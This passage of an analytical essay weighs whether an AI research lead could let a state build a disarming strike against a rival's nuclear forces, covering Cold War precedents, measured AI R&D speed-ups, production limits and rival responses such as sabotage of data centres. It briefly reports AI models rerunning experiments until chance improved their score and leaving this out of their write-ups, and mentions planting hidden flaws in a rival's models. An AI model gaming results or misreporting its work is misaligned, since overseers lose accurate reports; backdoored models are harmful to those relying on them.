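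The table leaves out programmes that failed, such as Artemis, the US Navy's attempt in the 1960s to search whole oceans with powerful sonar pulses. Engineers struggled to build a strong enough transmitter and to separate real echoes from false ones, and the project never became a working network. Finding every submarine may be more like Artemis than Polaris, which required difficult engineering but did not have to find an opponent who was hiding.

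These programmes took about three to five years, close to pimpale's estimate of two to five years for an AI-assisted breakout. But a disarming strike would need several such programmes at once, so AI would have to speed up the work considerably to finish within that range.

### How far the comparison holds

| Case | Advantage | How long it lasted | What ended it | Why the leader did not disarm its rival |
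|---|---|---|---|---|
| US monopoly, 1945–1949 | Only country with atomic bombs | 4 years | Soviet crash programme | Planners expected the Soviet army to fight on and take Western Europe; leaders did not want a preventive war |
| US superiority, 1949–1963 | About eight times as many weapons in 1962 | About 14 years | Growth of Soviet missile forces | Officials expected some Soviet weapons to survive |
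| Tracking of Soviet submarines, from about 1961 | Detection across whole oceans | About 20 years, shrinking from 1973 | Protected waters, then quieter boats | The Soviet Union still had its land-based missiles |
| Iraq, 1991 | Control of the air | 43 days | Ceasefire | Crews hid and used decoys; no confirmed kills by aircraft |
| Iran, 2025 | Control of the air | 12 days | Ceasefire | About half the launchers survived, by Israel's count |

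Five cases are too few to estimate a probability from, and the first three come from one rivalry. Nobody attempted a disarming strike in any of the five, so they are better evidence of what leaders were willing to risk than of whether a strike would have worked.

The Cold War cases give only limited reassurance that a rival would adapt in time. The American advantages lasted from four to about 20 years, while pimpale's breakout takes two to five. A rival that responded to an AI-made threat as slowly as the Soviet Union responded to SOSUS would be too late. The Soviet Union survived despite responding slowly because it had other forces and because American presidents did not want to attack. A future leader might be less cautious than Truman, Eisenhower or Kennedy, particularly if an AI system reported that none of the rival's nuclear weapons would survive an attack.

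Writers who expect AI to give one state a decisive advantage imagine a larger lead than any of these. The US Navy first combined its main quieting methods in the *Thresher*, deployed in 1961, and the Soviet Union probably did not adopt similar ones until the Victor III 17 years later. If AI made research ten times faster, a state two years ahead could gain about 20 years of ordinary progress. The submarine gap was nearly as long, but a gap of that size in submarines, satellites, missile defence and manufacturing all at once would be new. The Soviet Union could tolerate noisy submarines because it also had missiles in silos, but a state that was far behind in everything might have no safe nuclear force.

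The Soviet Union could also copy much of what the Americans did. Its spies obtained the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which Soviet scientists reproduced for their first test, and Walker told Moscow how well the Americans could hear its submarines. AI might make copying faster, since a spy could steal a trained model as a set of files. The spy's government would still need the chips to run it and the factories to build what it designed. Even with a working bomb design to copy, the Soviet Union took four years to get from Stalin's decree to its first test.

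## Measurements and forecasts of AI-assisted weapons development

The crash programmes of the Cold War took about three to five years each, and a disarming strike would need several such programmes at once. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI companies' own AI research, but there are still mostly only arguments and forecasts about how much it would speed up the development of missiles, satellites and submarines.

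### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying employee surveys and company data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

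The estimate is imprecise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

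If progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.) A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the algorithms. If c is the contribution of growing compute to the old rate of progress and a is the contribution of better algorithms, the old rate was

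c + a.

To double the total rate of progress while compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve 2 + c/a times as fast as before, where c and a are the past contributions of compute and algorithms. If c was between half of a and equal to a, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which matches Cotra's figure. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

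Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times faster for algorithms to improve two to three times faster. Easy improvements also run out sooner at the higher pace, which brings Cotra's rough estimate of the speed-up needed today to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

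In AI research, the field where AI helps most, making people ten times faster has perhaps only doubled the pace of progress, because experiments and compute did not speed up to match. Experiments are slower in weapons engineering than in AI research, so I expect the same increase in labour to speed up weapons development less.

### What AI can do without people

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI working alone could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently developed. Two models that had never seen the human technique were given 3,000 hours each on AI chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after adjusting for slower training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had apparently memorised the human technique still could not fully match it.

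*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a 2026 post on two case studies, describes a similar result. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both answers.

These results are compatible with METR's because METR measured people working with AI, including models that Anthropic has not released. A company can speed up a great deal while its staff still choose the ideas, and a weapons laboratory would presumably work the same way at first.

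Owen and Bye also found that both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's left it out. This problem would be more serious in a weapons programme. Suppose engineers test a tracking system that fails one time in ten. A batch of 20 trials has only a 12 per cent chance of containing no failures, but if the engineers run ten batches, there is a 73 per cent chance that at least one will contain none. A report on the best batch alone would make an unreliable system look ready for use, so people would have to spend time checking the results.

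The need for human review already limits the gains from AI in ordinary software development. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an *Ars Technica* story about a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review it. Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) tested AI models on office tasks that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, such as planning research projects. The best models met about 65 per cent of the standards the group would apply to a person.

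### How far this carries over to hardware

No comparable measurement of AI's effect on weapons engineering appears to be public. Pimpale cites an index by the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. The index estimates how much of an industry's work overlaps with what AI can do, not how much faster AI makes the work. It dates from 2021, before the current generation of models.

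Pimpale also notes early signs from AI companies, such as Anthropic training models on electrical engineering and demonstrating 3D modelling when it launched Claude Fable 5. In a longer essay, however, Pimpale considers mechanical design the more speculative case because models still often make mistakes about physical objects. Pimpale attributes these mistakes to a lack of training data, since people seldom write down everyday physical reasoning, and expects companies to buy the data if the skill becomes valuable.

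The software results probably carry over best to guidance code, circuit design, signal processing and satellite orbit planning, where a computer can check an answer quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that AI progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Whether a sensor can detect a quiet submarine in winter, for example, is hard to verify because someone has to put the sensor in the sea and wait for a submarine to pass.

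Security rules could increase or reduce AI's usefulness in weapons development. Pimpale argues that AI would save more in defence than in commercial aerospace, because defence firms do more paperwork and can hire only people with security clearances, while a government would need to clear an AI system only once. But secrecy also keeps useful data from the people training the models. A company can train a model on millions of public computer programs, but there is no public collection of failed warhead tests.

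### The bottleneck rule

Amdahl's law also works stage by stage. Imagine a ten-year weapons programme with four years of design, three of testing and three of production. If AI speeds up these stages by factors of x, y and z, the programme takes

4/x + 3/y + 3/z years.

Making design ten times faster cuts the total to 0.4 + 3 + 3 = 6.4 years. Making it a hundred times faster would save only about four more months. If design is ten times faster and testing and production each take half as long, the total falls to 0.4 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.4 years.

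It is unclear how AI would halve the testing. If the programme has twelve trials three months apart, better simulation might make six of them unnecessary. That is plausible for a rocket engine, which engineers understand well, but less plausible for a system meant to find launchers that a rival hides in ways nobody has seen. Dropping trials also leaves a leader with less evidence that the weapon works.

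Cotra's model is more optimistic than Amdahl's law because it lets extra thinking make up for missing experiments. In Cotra's model, if labour and experiments matter equally, researchers who work ten times faster make progress 3.2 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, if labour takes half the time, they make progress 1.8 times faster, and the gain can never reach 2 times. A reader discussing a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, similarly argued that if work other than coding takes half of a programming team's time and nothing can replace it, even instant coding can only double the team's output. Real weapons programmes probably fall between the two models.

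The stages also differ in how much a rival can see. In the unaided programme, the four years of design might stay secret, but satellites and spies could observe the six years of testing and production that follow. Faster design shortens the secret part to about five months but leaves the visible part at six years. Shortening the visible part requires faster testing and production, which cut it to three years in the example.

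A government in a hurry could overlap the stages. Starting production halfway through testing would cut the 3.4 years to about 2.7, but the government might then build thousands of units with a fault that a later trial exposes.

### Present rates of production

Production is the stage where outsiders can most easily compare what exists with what an attacker would need. American shipyards have recently delivered about 1.2 attack submarines a year, against a target of two. SpaceX launched more than 3,000 Starlink communications satellites in 2025. No company mass-produces space-based interceptors, so the table uses the Starlink rate for them as well as for radar satellites.

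| System | Recent rate | Quantity an attacker might want | Time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack submarines | 1.2 a year | 20, for searches of Russian and Chinese bastions | 17 years |
| Radar satellites | 3,000 a year | 1,000 | 4 months |
| Interceptors in orbit, congressional estimate | 3,000 a year | 7,800 | 2.6 years |
| Interceptors in orbit, Pimpale's plan | 3,000 a year | 100,000 | Never |

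The last entry is "never" because an interceptor lasts only about five years in low orbit. If 3,000 were launched each year, the constellation would stop growing at 15,000, because old interceptors would then fall as fast as new ones went up.

The table is too favorable to the attacker in one respect, because a Starlink satellite does not have to chase and hit an accelerating missile, and a factory that builds these satellites cannot simply switch to building interceptors. Production of existing interceptors expands much more slowly. In 2025, Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 of the latest Patriot interceptors, which protect small areas against shorter-range missiles. In January 2026, it signed a seven-year agreement with the Pentagon to raise output to about 2,000 a year. If the increase takes the full seven years, output will double about every four years.

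Governments have expanded production much faster in wartime. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, equivalent to doubling output every year for four years, without AI. It did this partly by converting car factories, and it could shift a large share of its existing economy into weapons. If satellite production doubled every year from 3,000 a year, the cumulative total would pass 100,000 early in the sixth year. That is slightly longer than the three to five years Pimpale expects it to take to build the interceptors.

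Submarines would take longer even at that pace. If yards started at 1.2 boats a year and doubled their output annually, they would deliver the twentieth boat in the fifth year, but they would have to keep finding new docks, nuclear reactors and trained welders.

### The case for an industrial explosion

Robots could remove the shortage of workers. Factories run by AI could then build more robots and factories, which would build still more. Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, call this an industrial explosion. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides it into three stages.

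In the first stage, AI tells each human worker what to do and spots mistakes. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and the robots and factories together could copy themselves about once a year using today's physical technology. In the third stage, very small machines assemble products almost atom by atom and might copy themselves in days or weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling times and the natural resources that could limit them.

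Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches the one-year figure using a different method. The US government publishes tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from every other industry, such as how much electricity and ore go into aluminium. Binder replaces human workers with robots and computer chips and calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Assuming no new inventions, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

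The main reason for the speed is that an economy can manufacture robots but not workers. Today another factory is useless without workers to staff it, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

Binder's economy would eventually double every year, but its first doubling after AGI arrives would take several years because there are few suitable robots and not enough machine tools to make more. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The military consequences in the first three or four years would therefore depend mostly on how a government used its existing factories.

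Robot production still has far to grow. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. If that continued, production would reach ten million a year in about four and a half years. However, Epoch AI trusts the figures for four-legged robots more, because the humanoid trend starts from a tiny base. Output of four-legged robots doubles every ten months, and at that rate humanoid production would take almost eight years to reach ten million a year. In the most comparable past cases, such as mobilisation for the Second World War, a sudden rise in demand made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times faster.

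### Objections to the industrial explosion

Binder answers the most basic objection, that AGI might be good at office work but bad at physical work, by pointing out that people already do skilled work through remote-controlled machines, including surgery and underwater construction. The hardware therefore exists, and only the control is missing. Any system able to do every remote job would need the same spatial reasoning and real-time control that robots require. That seems right, but a government could gain a large lead in research with an AI that falls well short of doing every remote job.

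Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in twenty, workers whose other tasks have been automated can move to it, so output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. This works less well for weapons, because a car worker cannot quickly become a nuclear-qualified welder, and a shortage of a few specialists may delay a whole submarine.

Energy and regulation would slow growth further. Binder estimates a doubling time closer to two years for an economy that gave up fossil fuels at today's costs. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. The second figure matters for an arms race because output spent on interceptors is not reinvested in production. A state that puts half its output into weapons grows more slowly than one that arms later, but waiting gives rivals time.

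Other critics think industry could grow faster than Forethought estimates. One reader of *The industrial explosion* asks why machines couldn't reproduce faster than living things, since a superintelligence could probably design something better than evolution did. David Manheim argues that the estimate for the first stage assumes too little variation in how productive workers are. If the best workers are many times more productive than average, AI that brought everyone up to their level would raise output by more than Forethought estimates. Both objections are reasonable, but the leading state would still have to build the machines in the first few years, and neither objection makes that much easier.

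Even a large industrial lead may not be enough to disarm a rival. Binder calculates that if economies double every year, a two-year head start gives the leader four times its rival's output. Even at the most favourable prices for interceptors in orbit, the leader would have to spend 16 times as much on defence as the rival spends on extra missiles. If both states devoted the same share of output to the contest, the leader would need a four-year head start, or nearly seven years if it had to outspend the rival 100 to 1. A shorter lead might be enough if the leader devoted a larger share of its output or first destroyed most of the missiles on the ground.

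### Published estimates of the time

Very few writers have given a numerical estimate of the breakout time. The best-known figures are for other things, such as when AI will reach a given level or how large a lead would be decisive.

The oldest of these is *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), in which Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn reported on workshops that the RAND Corporation held in 2017 with experts on nuclear strategy and AI. The discussions looked ahead to 2040. Aschenbrenner's essays followed in 2024. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how superintelligence might arrive during 2027. In November 2026, several of the same people revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which responded to METR's findings at Anthropic.

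| Author | Date | Starting event | Rival assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geist and Lohn, RAND | 2018 | None; gradual progress to 2040 | Nuclear powers in general | AI could undermine nuclear stability by 2040 |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Superintelligence | Mainly China | A lead of a couple of years decisive, perhaps even one of months |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Full automation of coding | China | Superintelligence within about a year |
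| Pimpale | 2026 | A sufficient lead in AI | The United States or China, whichever is behind; also Russia | Disarming strike possible in 2–5 years |
| Binder | August 2026 | AGI | Any state that automates later | Two-year head start gives four times the output |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | None; a forecast of dates | None | 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks |

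Only Pimpale's entry is a breakout time. It is a judgement based on a qualitative survey of submarines, launchers, missile defence and warning systems, because much of the information needed for a full calculation is classified. The essay's scenario takes place in the mid-2030s and depends on the attacker staying ahead of the defender's countermeasures.

The weakest part of Pimpale's estimate is its starting event, a state gaining a "sufficient" lead. Pimpale does not specify how large that lead must be, and treats some technologies as achievable with a small lead and others only with a very large one. This makes the estimate hard to test, because if a state had a two-year lead and failed to disarm its rival in five years, Pimpale could reasonably say the lead had not been sufficient.

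Aschenbrenner argues by analogy with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition defeated a large Iraqi army quickly and with few losses, thanks to technology he puts a few decades ahead. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of research into years, so a lead of a few years would produce a similar gap. The analogy supports his claim about conventional armies well but the claim about nuclear forces badly, because in the same war the coalition could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed a single mobile missile launcher.

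*AI 2027* is a story written one period at a time, based on trend extrapolations, war games and expert comments. In it, American officials wonder whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and whether a six-month lead might leave an opponent blind and defenceless. No calculation supports either possibility. Its writers have said that 2027 was their single most likely year at the time of publication, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

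RAND's 2040 date was the time horizon of a larger project on future security problems. The participants did not calculate it, and they disagreed about how much AI could do. They worried most that a state might come to doubt its own second-strike capability and respond dangerously, which could happen long before anyone could carry out a disarming attack. Geist later became one of the strongest sceptics about whether AI could find every launcher.

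The estimates therefore disagree less than they seem to. If AGI arrives in 2028, one state gains a sufficient lead in 2030, and breakout takes another four years, then breakout ends six years after AGI and four years after the lead. Both figures could be consistent with superintelligence in 2029. The main disagreement is over whether the leading state must build large amounts of hardware. Aschenbrenner's shortest estimate relies on hacking, while Pimpale's relies on satellites and interceptors.

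Earlier AGI would not necessarily shorten the breakout time. Pimpale's plan depends on cheap, fully reusable rockets. If a state gained its lead in 2028 instead of 2035, those rockets might not exist yet, and the state would then have to develop them as part of the programme.

### How weak the forecasts are

No state has ever disarmed a nuclear rival, so forecasters cannot check their breakout estimates against past results. They can check forecasts of AI progress, and the record from 2026 is a reason for caution. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

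In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that would replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that by August the group's forecasts had shortened only slightly and the group felt somewhat more confident in them.

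Three months later, the METR study surprised them. They calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive forecast in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent. They all now expect that, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company will have AI in 2027 that it would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

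The methods in the November update give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for that milestone. Most of them draw on METR's study or on figures from Anthropic's own staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, most of these dates would move later.

Breakout forecasts involve further unknowns. The next table starts from the 3.4-year programme described above and changes one input at a time.

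| Change | Programme length |
|---|---|
| None: design 10 times faster, testing and production twice as fast | 3.4 years |
| Design 100 times faster | 3.0 years |
| Design only 3 times faster | 4.3 years |
| Testing 5 times faster | 2.5 years |
| Testing no faster | 4.9 years |
| Production 10 times faster | 2.2 years |
| Production no faster | 4.9 years |
| Programme would have taken 20 years without AI instead of 10 | 6.8 years |

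The forecast depends most on how long a system would take to develop and produce without AI, which nobody knows for one that can find every submarine. Once design is fast, testing and production affect the total time more than design does. This is a problem for forecasters because nearly all the measurements are of work that resembles design.

The confidence a leader demands could matter even more. At one realistic trial a day, the 6,000 trials needed to show 99.95 per cent reliability would take more than 16 years. A leader who accepted 99 per cent would need about 300 trials, which would take ten months. One willing to trust simulations might skip most of the trials.

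A rival's countermeasures can also add years. If a new decoy forced the attacker to repeat half of the design, testing and production, the 3.4-year programme would take 1.7 years longer. Two such setbacks would double its length to 6.8 years.

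## How rival states could use the time

A threatened state could protect its nuclear forces, keep up in AI, interfere with the leader's AI programme or negotiate. Each takes time, and the state has to notice the threat before it can start.

### What a rival would notice

China's new silo fields give some idea of how quickly outsiders notice a large military project. According to Kristensen and colleagues, China began building the fields in March 2020, and they cover about 3,000 square kilometres. Researchers outside government found the first field in commercial satellite pictures 15 months later, in June 2021. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and probably knew sooner.

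Learning what the silos contain has taken much longer. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of the 320. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading, though they may have missed it. Similarly, a rival would probably learn within a year or so that the leader was launching hundreds of radar satellites, but it might not know for years how well the satellites could find a mobile launcher.

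Software can't be photographed, but Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), expects China to follow American AI closely because American companies probably cannot keep Chinese spies out. China could still be surprised, because many influential people there doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence and might dismiss what the spies report. Predicting how a model will change the military balance is also much harder than finding out what it can do. Delaney thinks China would have time to react if AI took months or years to reach superintelligence, but perhaps not if a sudden breakthrough in algorithms caused the jump.

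Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war.

### How fast China has added weapons

China's nuclear build-up is the best recent example of a state responding to the fear of a disarming strike. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) uses Chinese-language sources to argue that the main cause was China's concern that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could defeat its small force. China came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011. Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16 set the size of the new force, silo digging began in 2020, and the Pentagon reported the first 100 or so loaded silos in 2025. That report came about 14 years after China's view of the threat changed, nine or ten years after the decision to expand, and five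 years after digging began.

China dug the silos quickly. The Pentagon judged that the three fields were probably complete in 2022, which means China built more than 100 silos a year. But in early 2024, American intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly. That spring, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos in one field, probably for repairs. A hurried response can produce weapons that do not work, and the government that ordered them may find out after others do.

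China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now, an average gain of 47 a year. To pass 1,000 by 2030, as the Pentagon expects, it would have to add about 95 a year, twice as many. There is reason to doubt that forecast, because the Pentagon itself says production slowed in 2024, and earlier American forecasts were far too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon counted that year.

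Kristensen and colleagues think China has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads but would need to make more to go far beyond that. By some estimates, two new reactors could produce 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 warheads at 4 kilograms each. China says the reactors are for civilian use. Zhang considers the supply of material a weaker constraint than people often assume.

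China could add 47 to 95 warheads a year, or 140 to 285 during a three-year breakout. They would help only if they survived an attack, but China stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles, many of them in a central depot under the Qinling mountains. Moving existing warheads onto dispersed launchers would strengthen the deterrent sooner than making new ones. But Xi would have to hand those warheads to a missile force whose commanders he has repeatedly purged.

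### Russia after New START

Russia has developed new kinds of weapon as well as replacing old ones. In 2018 President Putin presented several of the new ones as a response to America's 2002 withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences. One of them, the Avangard hypersonic glider, entered service in December 2019, 17 years after the treaty ended. The Burevestnik cruise missile and Poseidon underwater drone are still in development 24 years after it ended, though Russia said that a Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometres in a test in October 2025. Russia had little need to hurry, since its ordinary missiles could already overwhelm American defences.

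Russia and the United States have a quicker option since New START expired in February 2026: they could load spare warheads onto existing missiles. The treaty had limited each to 1,550 deployed warheads under its counting rules. Whether adding warheads improves a deterrent depends on the launcher. An American silo missile can carry three warheads instead of one, but an attacker would still have only one silo to destroy. If a submarine with 16 missiles carried six warheads on each instead of four, it would take 96 to sea instead of 64, and the attacker would still have to find it.

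SIPRI's count of deployed warheads dates from January 2026, a month before the treaty expired, so it cannot show whether either country has begun loading more since then. SIPRI thinks China, which was never a party to the treaty, may be deploying more of its warheads (Choi 2026, *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*).

The table compares how long different responses take.

| Response | Approximate time | Evidence | Main limit |
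|---|---|---|---|
| Disperse launchers and send more submarines to sea | Days to weeks | Uses existing forces | Crews cannot keep it up indefinitely |
| Load more warheads onto existing missiles | Months to a few years | Spare American and Russian warheads | Useless if the launcher does not survive |
| New submarine missile, in a crash programme | 4 years | Polaris, 1956–1960 | Needs a submarine that engineers can adapt |
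| Build silos and fill the first 100 | 5 years | China, 2020–2025 | Silos depend on launch on warning |
| New submarine class in peacetime | About 15 years | Britain's Dreadnought | Shipyards and trained workers |
| New kind of delivery system, without urgency | 17 years or more | Avangard, Burevestnik, Poseidon | Difficult testing |

Only the first two responses could comfortably be completed within a breakout of two to five years. A state that wants more submarines or missiles in time has to start before it is sure it needs them, or build them much faster than usual. AI could help it build faster, as it would also help the attacker.

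### Whether a rival could keep up in AI

Public comparisons put the best Chinese models some months behind the best American ones, and Pimpale estimates the lag at seven months. The military value of seven months depends on how fast AI is advancing. If progress runs at twice its old pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a seven-month lag equals 14 months of progress at the old pace. At ten times the old pace, it would equal nearly six years.

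If a rival stays seven months behind, the leader might have time to use a software advance but not to fill an orbit with interceptors. Slower routes to a disarming strike require a lag that keeps growing in calendar time.

Computing power is the most likely reason for the gap to grow. China has fewer advanced chips, and Delaney doubts that it could stay competitive even with copies of the same models. A country with a tenth of the chips could run a tenth as many AI researchers. If the United States advanced at twice the old pace while China stayed at the old pace, a gap worth seven months of Chinese progress would grow to 19 months after one year and 31 after two.

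Stealing a trained model would close most of the gap between a rival and the leading state in a day, but the gap would reopen unless the thefts continued. Delaney thinks that if China expected to catch up quickly, through theft or its own research, it might never feel threatened enough to do anything drastic.

Russia is in a much weaker position because its AI industry cannot compete with either country's. It could use models that others publish, or depend on China for better ones, but China might not share its best. Russia's large arsenal gives it more time than the smaller nuclear powers have, but it is less able to use that time to catch up. Delaney suggests this gives Russia more reason than China to attack the leader's AI programme.

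Britain and France are allies of the United States and might get access to American AI, so their main worry would be a Chinese or Russian lead. India, Pakistan and North Korea have smaller forces and no such alliance. North Korea would probably have to rely on concealment, its threat to Seoul and Chinese protection.

### Threatening the leader's AI programme

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A threatened state would begin with spying and covert interference, and could go on to cyberattacks on training runs and finally missile strikes on data centres. They think the leading AI powers already deter one another this way, because AI projects are relatively easy to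 sabotage. To make this deterrence more stable, they recommend that states clarify the steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections. They prefer deterrence to a voluntary moratorium, which they think states could not enforce.

A rival's threat to bomb American data centres depends on its nuclear weapons, because a state that couldn't strike back after a nuclear attack could not expect to survive the American response. The rival therefore has to use its power to sabotage before the leader can disarm it.

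Delaney breaks the proposal into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming that the previous ones hold:

- **China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).** The main reason for doubt is that even a superintelligence might be unable to neutralise China's nuclear weapons.
- **China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack (60 per cent).** It might instead fear escalation, or expect to catch up.
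- **The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).** It might instead move its AI work into hardened sites and continue.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. Each probability is one writer's judgement. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent.

Delaney's reason for doubting the first claim implies that a government confident in its second strike has little reason to sabotage anyone. The threat of sabotage is therefore most likely to come from a government that has lost that confidence, rightly or wrongly.

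The most common objection is that nobody can say when to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that no threshold is obvious and that intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. The leader could also add computing power a little at a time, so no single step seemed worth a fight. Delaney replies that an unclear line can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which intrusion into NATO airspace would lead NATO to shoot down its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew NATO would never shoot. China could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show the United States where the line was and leave time to negotiate.

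Delaney's reply is reasonable for cyberattacks and minor sabotage. It is less persuasive for missile strikes, where a misunderstanding could kill millions. China would probably need long-range missiles to hit data centres deep inside the United States, and the Americans could not tell from radar whether those missiles carried nuclear warheads.

Another problem is that the rival would do best to attack in the first months of a breakout, when it would have the least evidence that it needed to. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. Sabotage also does less damage as a weapons programme advances. In the earlier example of a 3.4-year breakout, AI finishes the design work in about five months. An attack on data centres in the second year would slow testing and production, but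 the leader would keep the finished designs and the factories.

A rival might get more from making the leader doubt its own AI. Delaney notes that China could plant hidden flaws in American models during training, or merely claim to have done so. If the leader sees even a one-in-ten chance that its AI's report is wrong, a strike becomes much harder to justify, as the earlier calculation showed. A believable claim of tampering could therefore protect a deterrent without destroying any computers. The leader could respond by retraining its models or checking them against others, but that would take time.

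Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer the critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is better to prepare rules for it. This is a good argument for clear communication and remote data centres, but it does not show that the threats would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* predicts that a doctrine built on such threats would make each side watch the other with near-paranoid intensity.

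### Preventive attack

A state could go beyond sabotage and start a war to stop its rival. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race. They think such a war is most likely if the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate others.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if it could see its rival's AI improving itself very quickly. They also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous,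 because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

History suggests that states are cautious about preventive attacks on powerful rivals. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it a month before China's first test. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Iraq then began a larger and better-hidden programme. If a state bombed a rival's data centres, the rival might similarly build the next ones underground.

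### Why a leader would sign an agreement

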